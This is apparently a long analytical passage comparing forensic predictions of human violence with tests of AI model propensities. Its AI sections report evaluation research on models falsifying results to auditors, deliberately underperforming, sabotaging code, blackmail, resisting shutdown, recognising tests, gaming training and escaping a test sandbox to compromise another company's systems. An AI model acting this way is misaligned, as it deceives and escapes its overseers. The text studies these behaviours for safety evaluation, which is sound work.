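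Experts also choose their cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 68% would accept a capital case from the prosecution, the defense or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defense. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those who would work for anyone averaged 3.33 and those who would refuse everyone averaged 2.69. The experts available to prosecutors therefore favor the death penalty somewhat more than their profession does, although their average was still on the opposing half of the scale.

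Only some of the experts in the 2013 experiment were biased, and those who were probably would not have recognized it. Murrie told PBS, in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts*, that everybody thought allegiance was a problem and "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". Older experts suspected younger ones, and those in public jobs suspected those in private practice. Cross-examination is poorly suited to exposing this kind of bias because an expert who sincerely denies it will sound honest.

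Reminding experts of their duty to be impartial may not help much either. Short gave some participants a description of that duty before they judged whether a police interrogation had been coercive, and they sided with the defense materials as much as the others did. But the experiment had only 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hiding which side hired the expert until they have finished scoring seems more promising because it doesn't depend on willpower. Palo Alto University recommends this where possible. Some Australian courts make opposing experts meet outside the courtroom to work through their differences.

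### How often lawyers challenge a test

A judge can also exclude a bad test before the jury hears about it. Neal, Slobogin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, examined how often this happens. They first collected 364 tests that forensic experts reported using in legal cases, including intelligence tests, personality tests and risk tools. Researchers had tested about 90% of them in some way, but only about 40% had generally favorable reviews in standard reference works.

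The review also reports that the field generally accepts 67% of the tests for which information on acceptance existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Psychological Assessment in Legal Contexts* explains that such information existed for only about half of the tests, so the researchers could confirm acceptance for only about a third of the full list. Acceptance was only weakly related to quality, which is a problem for courts that use a field's approval as a sign that a method works.

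Neal and colleagues then looked at 372 federal cases from 2016 to 2018 that involved at least one of 30 selected tests. Lawyers challenged the admissibility of a test, or of testimony based on it, in 19 cases (5.1%), and judges excluded the evidence in six of them. Nobody challenged the three tests with the worst reviews and no general acceptance.

A low number of challenges would be fine if nearly all the tests were good, or if lawyers attacked the bad ones in cross-examination instead. The study can't rule out the second possibility because it counted only attempts to exclude evidence. But a competent lawyer should try to exclude the three worst tests, and many lawyers probably don't know how poor the tests are.

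Challenges often failed because the trial judge decided that a test's weaknesses affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether the jury could hear it. Appeals courts then tended to defer to the trial judge, according to SADO's *Study Finds Courts Failing to Filter out 'Junk Science'* (2020). White had used much the same reasoning in *Barefoot*. This reasoning leaves the jury mainly responsible for spotting bad predictions.

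### Which experts jurors believe

Daniel Krauss and several colleagues gave mock jurors a Texas death penalty case in which an expert testified about the defendant's dangerousness. In some versions the expert gave a clinical opinion, and in others the expert relied on an actuarial tool. Krauss and Sales (2001), in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, found that the clinical opinion influenced the mock jurors more, even when they saw the other side challenge the expert's testimony.

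In 2003, Krauss and Lee published a second experiment that also found clinical testimony more persuasive. These findings are nearly the opposite of what White expected. Cross-examination may make jurors more skeptical of an expert without changing their preference for the weaker kind of evidence.

Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004), in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, looked for an explanation in the theory that people process information in two ways, one analytical and the other intuitive and emotional. Jurors who rely on intuition would find a psychiatrist's description of a cold, remorseless man more convincing than a percentage calculated for a group of strangers, because they can imagine the man. If this is right, a judge could perhaps weaken this preference by getting jurors to think more analytically, though that is difficult when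 the case involves a brutal murder.

Jurors may also be bad at noticing how much an expert knows. In a mock-jury experiment by Parrott and colleagues, the expert's level of knowledge made little practical difference to the jurors' decisions. The jurors found the less knowledgeable expert more likable.

The Capital Jury Project studied real jurors from death penalty cases in several states. *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project* (2021) reports that almost half believed they knew what the punishment should be before the sentencing phase began. Experts on future violence usually testify in that phase, so these jurors had largely made up their minds before hearing them. They might still have changed their minds, and people don't remember very reliably when they decided something. But the finding suggests that both a bad prediction and a good rebuttal may matter less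 than lawyers think.

According to the same overview, jurors may react badly to a defense expert unless other witnesses and information support the expert's opinion. A life sentence is more likely when jurors react well. A defense expert can therefore help, as White thought, but a lawyer with little money for investigation will struggle to find the supporting evidence.

### Judges who overrule the score

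Judges have more practice than jurors, and they often rely heavily on experts. Short describes a 2015 survey in which 75 Canadian judges read partial court transcripts that included an expert's risk assessment. About 77% accepted the whole assessment, 22% accepted parts of it, and one judge ignored it. But these judges were deciding a case on paper, and judges in real courtrooms often depart from a risk tool's recommendations.

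The best evidence on this comes from the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss in their 2026 review. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors to help judges decide on release before trial. Judges saw the PSA's recommendation in only some of the cases. They followed it about 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often they wrongly released or wrongly restricted people.

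The comparison of errors is more useful than the 70% figure, which doesn't measure the tool's influence because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them. The comparison suggests that the score did little good or harm, although a trial of this size could miss a difference of two or three percentage points.

Judges may be right to ignore a recommendation. Another analysis of the same trial found that the PSA on its own would have made more errors than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. Other tools may deserve more trust. Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges with a machine-learning program and found that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of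 something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the program could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures. Most of these failures were missed court dates, so the estimates are relevant to bail but are weak evidence about predicting violence. The selective labels problem also affects the estimates, though the researchers reduced it by comparing strict and lenient judges.

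Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on the judge and the reason. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some of them made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predicted misconduct. Meehl's broken-leg exception therefore does occur in real courts, but some judges also make exceptions without good reason.

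Overrides can also introduce prejudice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice partly based on the offender's age, job, marital status and race, and that these departures led to longer sentences for Black offenders. The tool also influenced judges less over time. So far, the evidence points more toward judges using risk scores selectively, sometimes for bad reasons, than toward judges following them blindly, as critics often fear.

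### Language models as evaluators

A program that scores cases would not favor the lawyer who hired it in order to get more work. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, compared how human experts and large language models assessed invented offenders using the third version of the HCR-20. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did and consistently gave higher risk scores. They focused on the offender's history and often recommended closer supervision, while the humans gave more weight to recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation.

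Models that learned from similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The study's offenders were invented, so there are no real outcomes to show whether the models' scores were too high or the humans' too low. The models' emphasis on history isn't obviously wrong, because the historical items of the HCR-20 have predicted violence about as well as the full list. But a court that adopted such scores without checking them against real outcomes could confine more people for no good reason.

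The study also doesn't test allegiance. A lawyer could still choose which records to give a model, or try several prompts and submit the answer that most helps their case.

### Mock trials and real ones

Mock jurors know that nobody will die because of their verdict. They usually spend an hour or two on a written or recorded case, and many studies use students. Real jurors sit through days of evidence, see the victim's family and deliberate with eleven others. The form of an expert's testimony could matter less to real jurors, because it is a smaller part of what they hear, or more, because people facing a frightening decision are more likely to welcome a confident doctor. The experiments by Krauss and colleagues are therefore good evidence that people find clinical testimony persuasive, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many death sentences it causes.

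Murrie's experiment is more convincing because nearly all the participants believed the case was real and were doing their ordinary work. It probably understates experts' allegiance to the side that hired them, since they had only brief contact with the lawyer and all read identical files. Studies of judges use real decisions, but mostly from American bail hearings, where judges predict behavior over a few months, often whether the defendant will miss a court date. Researchers can randomly decide whether to give a judge a risk score, because either choice seems acceptable, but they can't randomly expose real capital defendants to an unreliable psychiatrist. The evidence about juries, which White trusted most, is therefore likely to remain the weakest.

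## Tests of AI propensities and how well they predict behaviour

Researchers can give an AI model the same test a thousand times and count what it does, whereas they can't rerun a death penalty trial with different experts. It is therefore fairly easy to measure how a model behaves during a test, but much harder to find out whether it will behave the same way in real use.

### What each method observes

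Researchers and developers mostly use four methods to assess propensities:

| Method | What they observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model's written answer about a described situation | What it would do in that situation |
| Staged agent task | What the model does with software tools in an invented setting | What it would do with real tools and real consequences |
| Audit | Problems that an auditor finds in a large set of conversations | How common and serious the model's problems are overall |
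| Records of deployed use | Misbehavior that somebody noticed in real use | How often the model misbehaves, including when nobody notices |

Predicting behaviour from a questionnaire takes the most inference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example in which a model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Choosing safety shows that the model can identify the approved answer, but is weak evidence of how it would look after a child.

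Some text-only tests get the model to carry out the behaviour being tested. The MASK benchmark, a standard set of 1,000 test scenarios, pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise gives as the truth, and a model that does so has actually lied, even though the test is only a chat. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the results for CWM, a model that writes computer code. With refusals counted as honest, CWM was honest 44.8% of the time when the judge saw only its final replies, and 55.5% when the judge also saw the reasoning it wrote before replying.

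Meta then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The new prompt told CWM to think through any conflict between the request and what it knew, which raised the first figure to about 57%. Since all of these numbers come from the same model, an honesty rate means little without the instructions and judging method used to produce it.

In staged agent tasks, models take actions as well as answer questions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing capabilities. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The goals in the system prompt significantly affected the results, so a rate from one scenario may not predict well how the model behaves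 under a user's ordinary instructions.

Newer models also misbehave in such tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other things. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), agents that came across wrongdoing contacted outsiders up to 43.4% of the time, and their behavior varied with the field they worked in. People disagree about whether an agent that reports fraud to outsiders is misbehaving, and until they settle that question, the rate can't count for or against a model.

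An auditor, often another AI model, looks through many conversations for anything that seems wrong. This can uncover misbehavior that nobody thought to test for, but only if it occurs in those conversations and the auditor recognizes it.

Records of deployed use avoid the artificial setting of tests. *Deviant Machines* (2026) analyzes 18 incidents involving AI agents between February and September 2026, using sources such as developers' disclosures, government reports and victims' accounts. It could include only incidents that somebody observed and disclosed, so a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

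Companies also collect plenty of data about ordinary use, such as clicks, returning users and completed tasks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these figures measure whether a product achieves the company's goals. They don't measure, for example, whether the product helps users check its answers, so they can't confirm the claims about alignment that developers base on benchmarks.

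### What the popular benchmarks leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six well-known benchmarks cover the propensities in the European Commission's code of practice. They had an AI model sort all 194,955 questions, after checking its classifications against those of human experts on a sample of 597. More than 100,000 questions tested for a tendency to make things up. Only 15 tested for power-seeking and similar behavior, and none tested whether a model would collude with other AI systems.

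Some of the large numbers also overstate how well the benchmarks cover a propensity. Most of the questions about making things up came from a general-knowledge exam, where a wrong answer may show only that the model didn't know. The 813 questions on misalignment with human intentions mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories. However, the study left out staged agent tasks such as the blackmail scenario, so it shows a gap only in the most popular benchmarks.

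Developers may also run tests without publishing the results. Meta tested CWM for power-seeking and resistance to correction and reported finding nothing concerning, but it withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies equally to Meta's claim that it found nothing concerning.

The average score on a broad benchmark can hide a specific problem. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measured 37 behaviors and looked for a general factor behind them. Self-preservation was the only behavior that ran against the general pattern, so a good overall score gives little assurance that a model won't resist being shut down.

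### Too much, too little and the band in between

Most benchmarks report a propensity as a simple rate, such as how often a model lied. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted a measure that could predict behavior on new tasks. Their formula assumes that every task has an "ideal band", a range of a propensity within which a model is likely to succeed:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

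Here θ is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first σ is close to 0 if the model has much too little of the propensity, and the second is close to 0 if it has much too much. Success is likely only when both are high.

The number *a* controls how sharply success falls at the band's edges, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at exactly 1. Both depend on *r*, half the width of the band: *a* = *a*₀ + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *a*₀ is a starting value, and *A* = 1/σ(*ar*)². Without this adjustment, a narrow band would lower even the best model's chance of success. Suppose a model biased towards red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias could make it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model could have a stronger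 bias and still choose correctly. A model with no bias towards red should succeed at both.

We can apply the formula to the earlier choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The researchers put the band for this choice at −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With *a*₀ = 1, *a* is about 1.65 and *A* about 1.08. A model in the middle of the band, at −1, is certain to choose correctly. The probability of a correct choice falls to about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3, where the model is so cautious that it nearly always takes the $10.

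If too much of a trait never hurts, *u* is infinite and the second σ equals 1. The formula then reduces to a standard one for capabilities, so the same mathematics covers both propensities and capabilities.

To measure θ, the researchers gave twelve models about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities. Another AI model estimated the band for each question, and the researchers then calculated which value of θ best explained the right and wrong answers. They also used system prompts to push the models toward seven levels of each propensity. In most cases, the measured value closely followed the prompted level, with a correlation of at least 0.9. This is good evidence that the method detects a change when there is one. Exceptions included a model called Nemo, whose measured introversion had a correlation of only 0.12 with the prompted level.

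Using propensities as well as capabilities improved predictions slightly. The researchers used 360 questions about short texts, half of which the texts did not answer, and trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. One version used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. Another also used each question's rating for "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions one knows too little about. Adding this rating raised the average AUC from about 0.676 to 0.694.

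On six ordinary exams, propensity ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 when the exam was new to the program and by almost nothing when it was not. The improvement on new exams is encouraging because developers need to predict behavior in new situations. But the program was predicting whether exam answers were correct, which is very different from predicting sabotage. The ratings also seem to have described the questions rather than the models' measured propensities, so the result is only indirect evidence that measured propensities predict behavior.

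In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. They released 8,376 multiple-choice questions set in high-risk contexts such as cybersecurity and financial advice. One AI model wrote each question with an intended band, and another estimated the band without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, the two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and differed by at most one level at each end for 83.2%.

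The researchers checked the questions but did not use them to estimate any model's propensities, so nobody can tell yet whether models that score high on need for power are more likely to seek power. They also note that some distinctions from human psychology may not apply to AI systems.

### Why an answer may not predict an action

The new battery consists of short questions with fixed options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize using such tests to infer how an agent will behave from the answers of the language model it is built on. An agent has a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and memory, and turns its text into actions. A questionnaire has construct validity for agents only if the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold and its behavior is similar enough across real situations.

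They doubt the first condition because answering a question differs from acting as an agent in four ways. The first is the input. In a questionnaire, a model might read that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. A real agent might have to piece this together from an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. The questionnaire makes the moral issue explicit, but the agent may notice it only halfway through another task, or not at all.

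The output differs too, because an agent can combine many small actions that each look harmless. It also responds to the results of its earlier actions, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Its scaffold changes how it processes information, for example by making it plan.

Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. Models often change their answers when researchers reword a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one must be a bad prediction of what it would do. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two studies. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then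 behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

Other parts of their evidence are weaker. In one study, a scaffold increased how often a model's solutions to machine-learning problems beat the median human, from 13.6% to 59.1%. This shows that scaffolds increase capability, but a more capable agent could have the same propensities.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests one reason a model's answers might not match its actions. A model may be able to explain what an action would lead to, yet give that knowledge little weight after a long effort to get past an obstacle. A questionnaire would then measure what the model knows about consequences, but the model's behavior would depend on whether that knowledge affects its choice at the time.

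The best defence of questionnaires is that they can be useful without matching behaviour exactly. If models that gave worse answers also tended to behave worse as agents, testers could use an easily run questionnaire to help decide which models need closer testing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is open. But they are right to put the burden of proof on people who use questionnaires to call a model safe.

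Testing agents directly would only partly solve the problem, because customers can put a model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and a good result with one scaffold may not carry over to another.

### When a model recognizes a test

Even a realistic staged task can mislead if the model detects that it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

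These figures depend on the method. Transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more like real use to every model that judged them, so the benchmark partly measures writing style. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. They treat their results as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

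*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), found that GPT-5.2 identified 98.9 to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

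A model that recognizes a test may behave no differently, better because it expects someone to be checking, or worse because it recognizes that the scenario isn't real. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognizes an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the testers will reward it for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. The test result would then overstate the risk. OpenAI also found that some models reasoned so elaborately about how they were being judged that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

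The obvious way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, the share of test runs in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model brought up testing so often. Declining seems more useful than reporting a reassuring number that the evaluator didn't trust.

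But a model that never mentions testing may still have recognized the test. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished tests from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which replies did (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Some of this mismatch may come from measuring the pattern poorly, since an AUC just above 0.7 leaves room for many errors. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, most of the models they tried mentioned testing more, which suggests that the pattern is related to awareness.

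Training can make a test unreliable even if the model doesn't recognize the test, which probably explains why training on blackmail scenarios didn't improve Claude's results on separate audits. Anthropic eventually chose training examples that looked quite different from those scenarios, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or escaping oversight. Later Claude models passed the blackmail test and also continued to improve on other behaviors in Anthropic's wider automated assessment, which makes their blackmail score more believable.

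Models may also try to influence what training does to them. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior according to how it will affect later versions of the model. If a model acts a certain way in training so that its successors keep a goal, which could be a bad one, that behavior is poor evidence of what it will do when it has no such reason. Models seem to do this only sometimes, so it probably doesn't explain most test results.

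### Forecasting behavior too rare to show up in a test

A realistic test can still be too small to detect rare behaviour. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous reply, a million requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, but a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of small tests. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. They therefore estimated the probability that each request would produce the harmful behavior, and looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they considered more requests. If *p* is the probability for the most dangerous request among *n*, they found that roughly

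−ln *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 requests works 0.01% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Then −ln *p* is 9.21 in the first case and 6.91 in the second, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will work about 0.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A developer could see the danger coming without ever having seen a request that works reliably.

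Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because they might lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

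Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for key information. The forecasts in that experiment were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

They also forecast misaligned choices, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying information out. They varied the system prompt, since companies give a model many different roles. On average, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the results may not apply to agents.

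The method also assumes that the requests in the test resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues changed the number of requests but not their type. They point out that attackers adapt to a new model and users find new uses for it, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts would be after either change.

### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of how new models would behave with how they behaved after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August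 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the results.

They first asked whether each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. Among the kinds that changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of these kinds. On those, the older test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time. A test made of difficult cases can help find weaknesses but still poorly predict whether a new model will misbehave more often.

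Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast could get a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. A fairer comparison is with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no more accurate overall. It did better on the kinds whose rates had changed by at least half, where it was more accurate on 8 of 11.

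The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of this mismatch.

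If the method's grader can't detect some subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate anyway. The main study also left out business customers and the coding product Codex, so it mostly covers ordinary chat. For agents, the researchers had another AI model imitate the responses of real software tools. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge could no longer tell its responses from real ones.

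Outside researchers can't normally get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat test correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Its predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders could use this method as a rough check on a company's claims.

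The simulation is a good way to predict common misbehavior. GPT-5.2 rarely classified simulated conversations as tests, and did so only slightly more often than with real ones. The simulation is much less useful for rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Staged tasks target these rarer, more serious failures, but there seems to be no comparable study of whether their results predict later incidents. *Pressure Reveals Character* leaves a comparison between its scores and incident reports to future work. The 18 incidents in *Deviant Machines* would be a small start, but a researcher would also need to know how often the same agents did similar work without incident.

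## Where the comparison between people and AI models holds and fails

Nobody seems to have studied directly whether AI models are easier or harder to predict than people, so any answer has to be an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. A few publications draw related comparisons. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of human crime can explain what happens when AI agents interact. The law article *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that worries about AI alignment closely resemble, and are sometimes the same as, those the law has faced for centuries in governing people. Baker Botts' *What Kind of Person Is Your AI Model?* compares developers' published rules for their models to codes of professional conduct, and suggests that these rules, together with outside checks, let customers judge a model's character.

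*Deviant Machines* takes the comparison furthest, applying eleven families of theories, most of them about human crime, to its 18 incidents. Theories about opportunity fit best, because they concern who was guarding the target rather than the offender's motives. Theories about emotion or self-control fit badly. According to one, offenders tend to be impulsive, but in each of four incidents at Anthropic, a single copy of Claude kept working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The predictors that courts use for people also fit badly, because almost none of the VRAG's items, which include marriage, drinking and trouble at school, has a counterpart in a model.

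These authors mostly want to explain or govern AI behavior, which is different from predicting it accurately. Some features of AI models make prediction easier, and others make it harder.

### Running the same model again

Imrey and Dawid suggest thinking of violence as what happens when a provocation is stronger than a person's resistance to it that day. Whether a man hits someone may depend on how drunk he is and whether there is a weapon within reach. What he does over the next five years is one of many "life scenarios" he could have had. Researchers observe only that one, so they can estimate the rate of violence among people like him but not his own risk.

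Researchers can run a model through the same scenario a thousand times. If it misbehaves in 300 runs, 30% is a good estimate of that model's own rate of misbehavior in that scenario, so the objection that the figure describes a group doesn't apply. This is probably the biggest advantage of predicting the behavior of models instead of people.

Researchers can also change one detail of a model's situation and test it again to see what difference the detail makes. A parole board can't release the same prisoner once with a job and once without to compare the results. During a security exercise, one of Anthropic's models recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. According to *Deviant Machines*, the rate of attacks fell significantly when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized.

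Researchers can also look inside a model, though the advantage this offers is so far mostly unrealized. *Poser* (2024), an early experiment, tried to tell well-behaved models from ones that only faked good behavior. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity exposed the faker 98% of the time, and searching for internal patterns linked to suspicious concepts did so 71% of the time. But the researchers had created the fakers themselves, so they knew what they were looking for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers still don't understand models' internals well enough for a rigorous safety assessment, and that practically all useful assessments are based on behavior.

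Testing a model also doesn't deprive anyone of liberty. A false alarm may delay a useful product, but it doesn't keep a harmless person in a maximum-security hospital for 14 years. New York discovered how badly its hospitals had overestimated the dangerousness of the Baxstrom patients only because a court forced it to move them. A developer can run that kind of experiment at any time by removing the safeguards from a copy of a model and watching what it does.

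Tests can still hurt people outside the laboratory. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security test had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues warn that a test could cause the harm it is supposed to forecast if it lets an unreleased model work on live systems. Their solution is to simulate the systems, which is safer but can make the test less realistic.

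### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If it fails at a rate of *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^10,000

This drops below 5% once *p* is higher than about 0.03%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. For any large number of clean tests *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*:

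| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with as many as 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number could also be zero, since the tests only set an upper limit. A popular model can be expected to have far more than 100 million uses. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day.

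The clean record gives very little reassurance if each failure could help somebody make a weapon, though even 30,000 failures would hardly matter if each were just a rude reply.

Even so, nobody could collect this much evidence about a person. Billie Wayne Coble spent 18 years on death row without a disciplinary report. If we treat each year as an independent test, the same formula shows only that his yearly risk of getting a report was below about 15%.

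The calculation for the model depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, and a model that passes a scenario once nearly always passes it again, the evidence is closer to 100 tests than to 10,000. The limit would then be about 3%.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test could have a 0% failure rate in the tests and any failure rate in real use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

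Williams and colleagues suggest getting more out of a limited number of tests by choosing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for that choice. If 1% of conversations contained all the danger, 10,000 clean tests on that 1% would lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate to 0.0003%. But the testers would have to know which 1% it was, and a new kind of failure may well turn up outside it.

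### No base rate and too few models

Studies of released patients and prisoners gave courts at least a rough idea of how often such people become violent. No such base rate exists for AI catastrophes, because no model has yet caused the kind of disaster that the most serious safety tests are meant to prevent. Without one, nobody can calculate how often a test's warnings are correct, however accurate the test is.

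Less serious incidents could serve as a substitute, as near misses do in aviation. But *Deviant Machines* found only one source that counted the uneventful cases as well as the bad ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran 122 security tests in July 2026, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of them, or about 8%. With so few tests, the true rate could be between about 4% and 15%. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so the figure describes those conditions and not ordinary use. Nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

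Researchers can run an AI model a great many times, but they have very few models to compare. The VRAG's designers followed 618 men, which let them compare each man's score with what he did later. A similar comparison for AI would require hundreds of different models, each with a test score and a record of what it did in use. Ten million runs of one model can't replace them, because those runs produce only one score to compare with one record. All nine men in the VRAG's top band were violent again, but with so few men the margin of error was still 30 percentage points.

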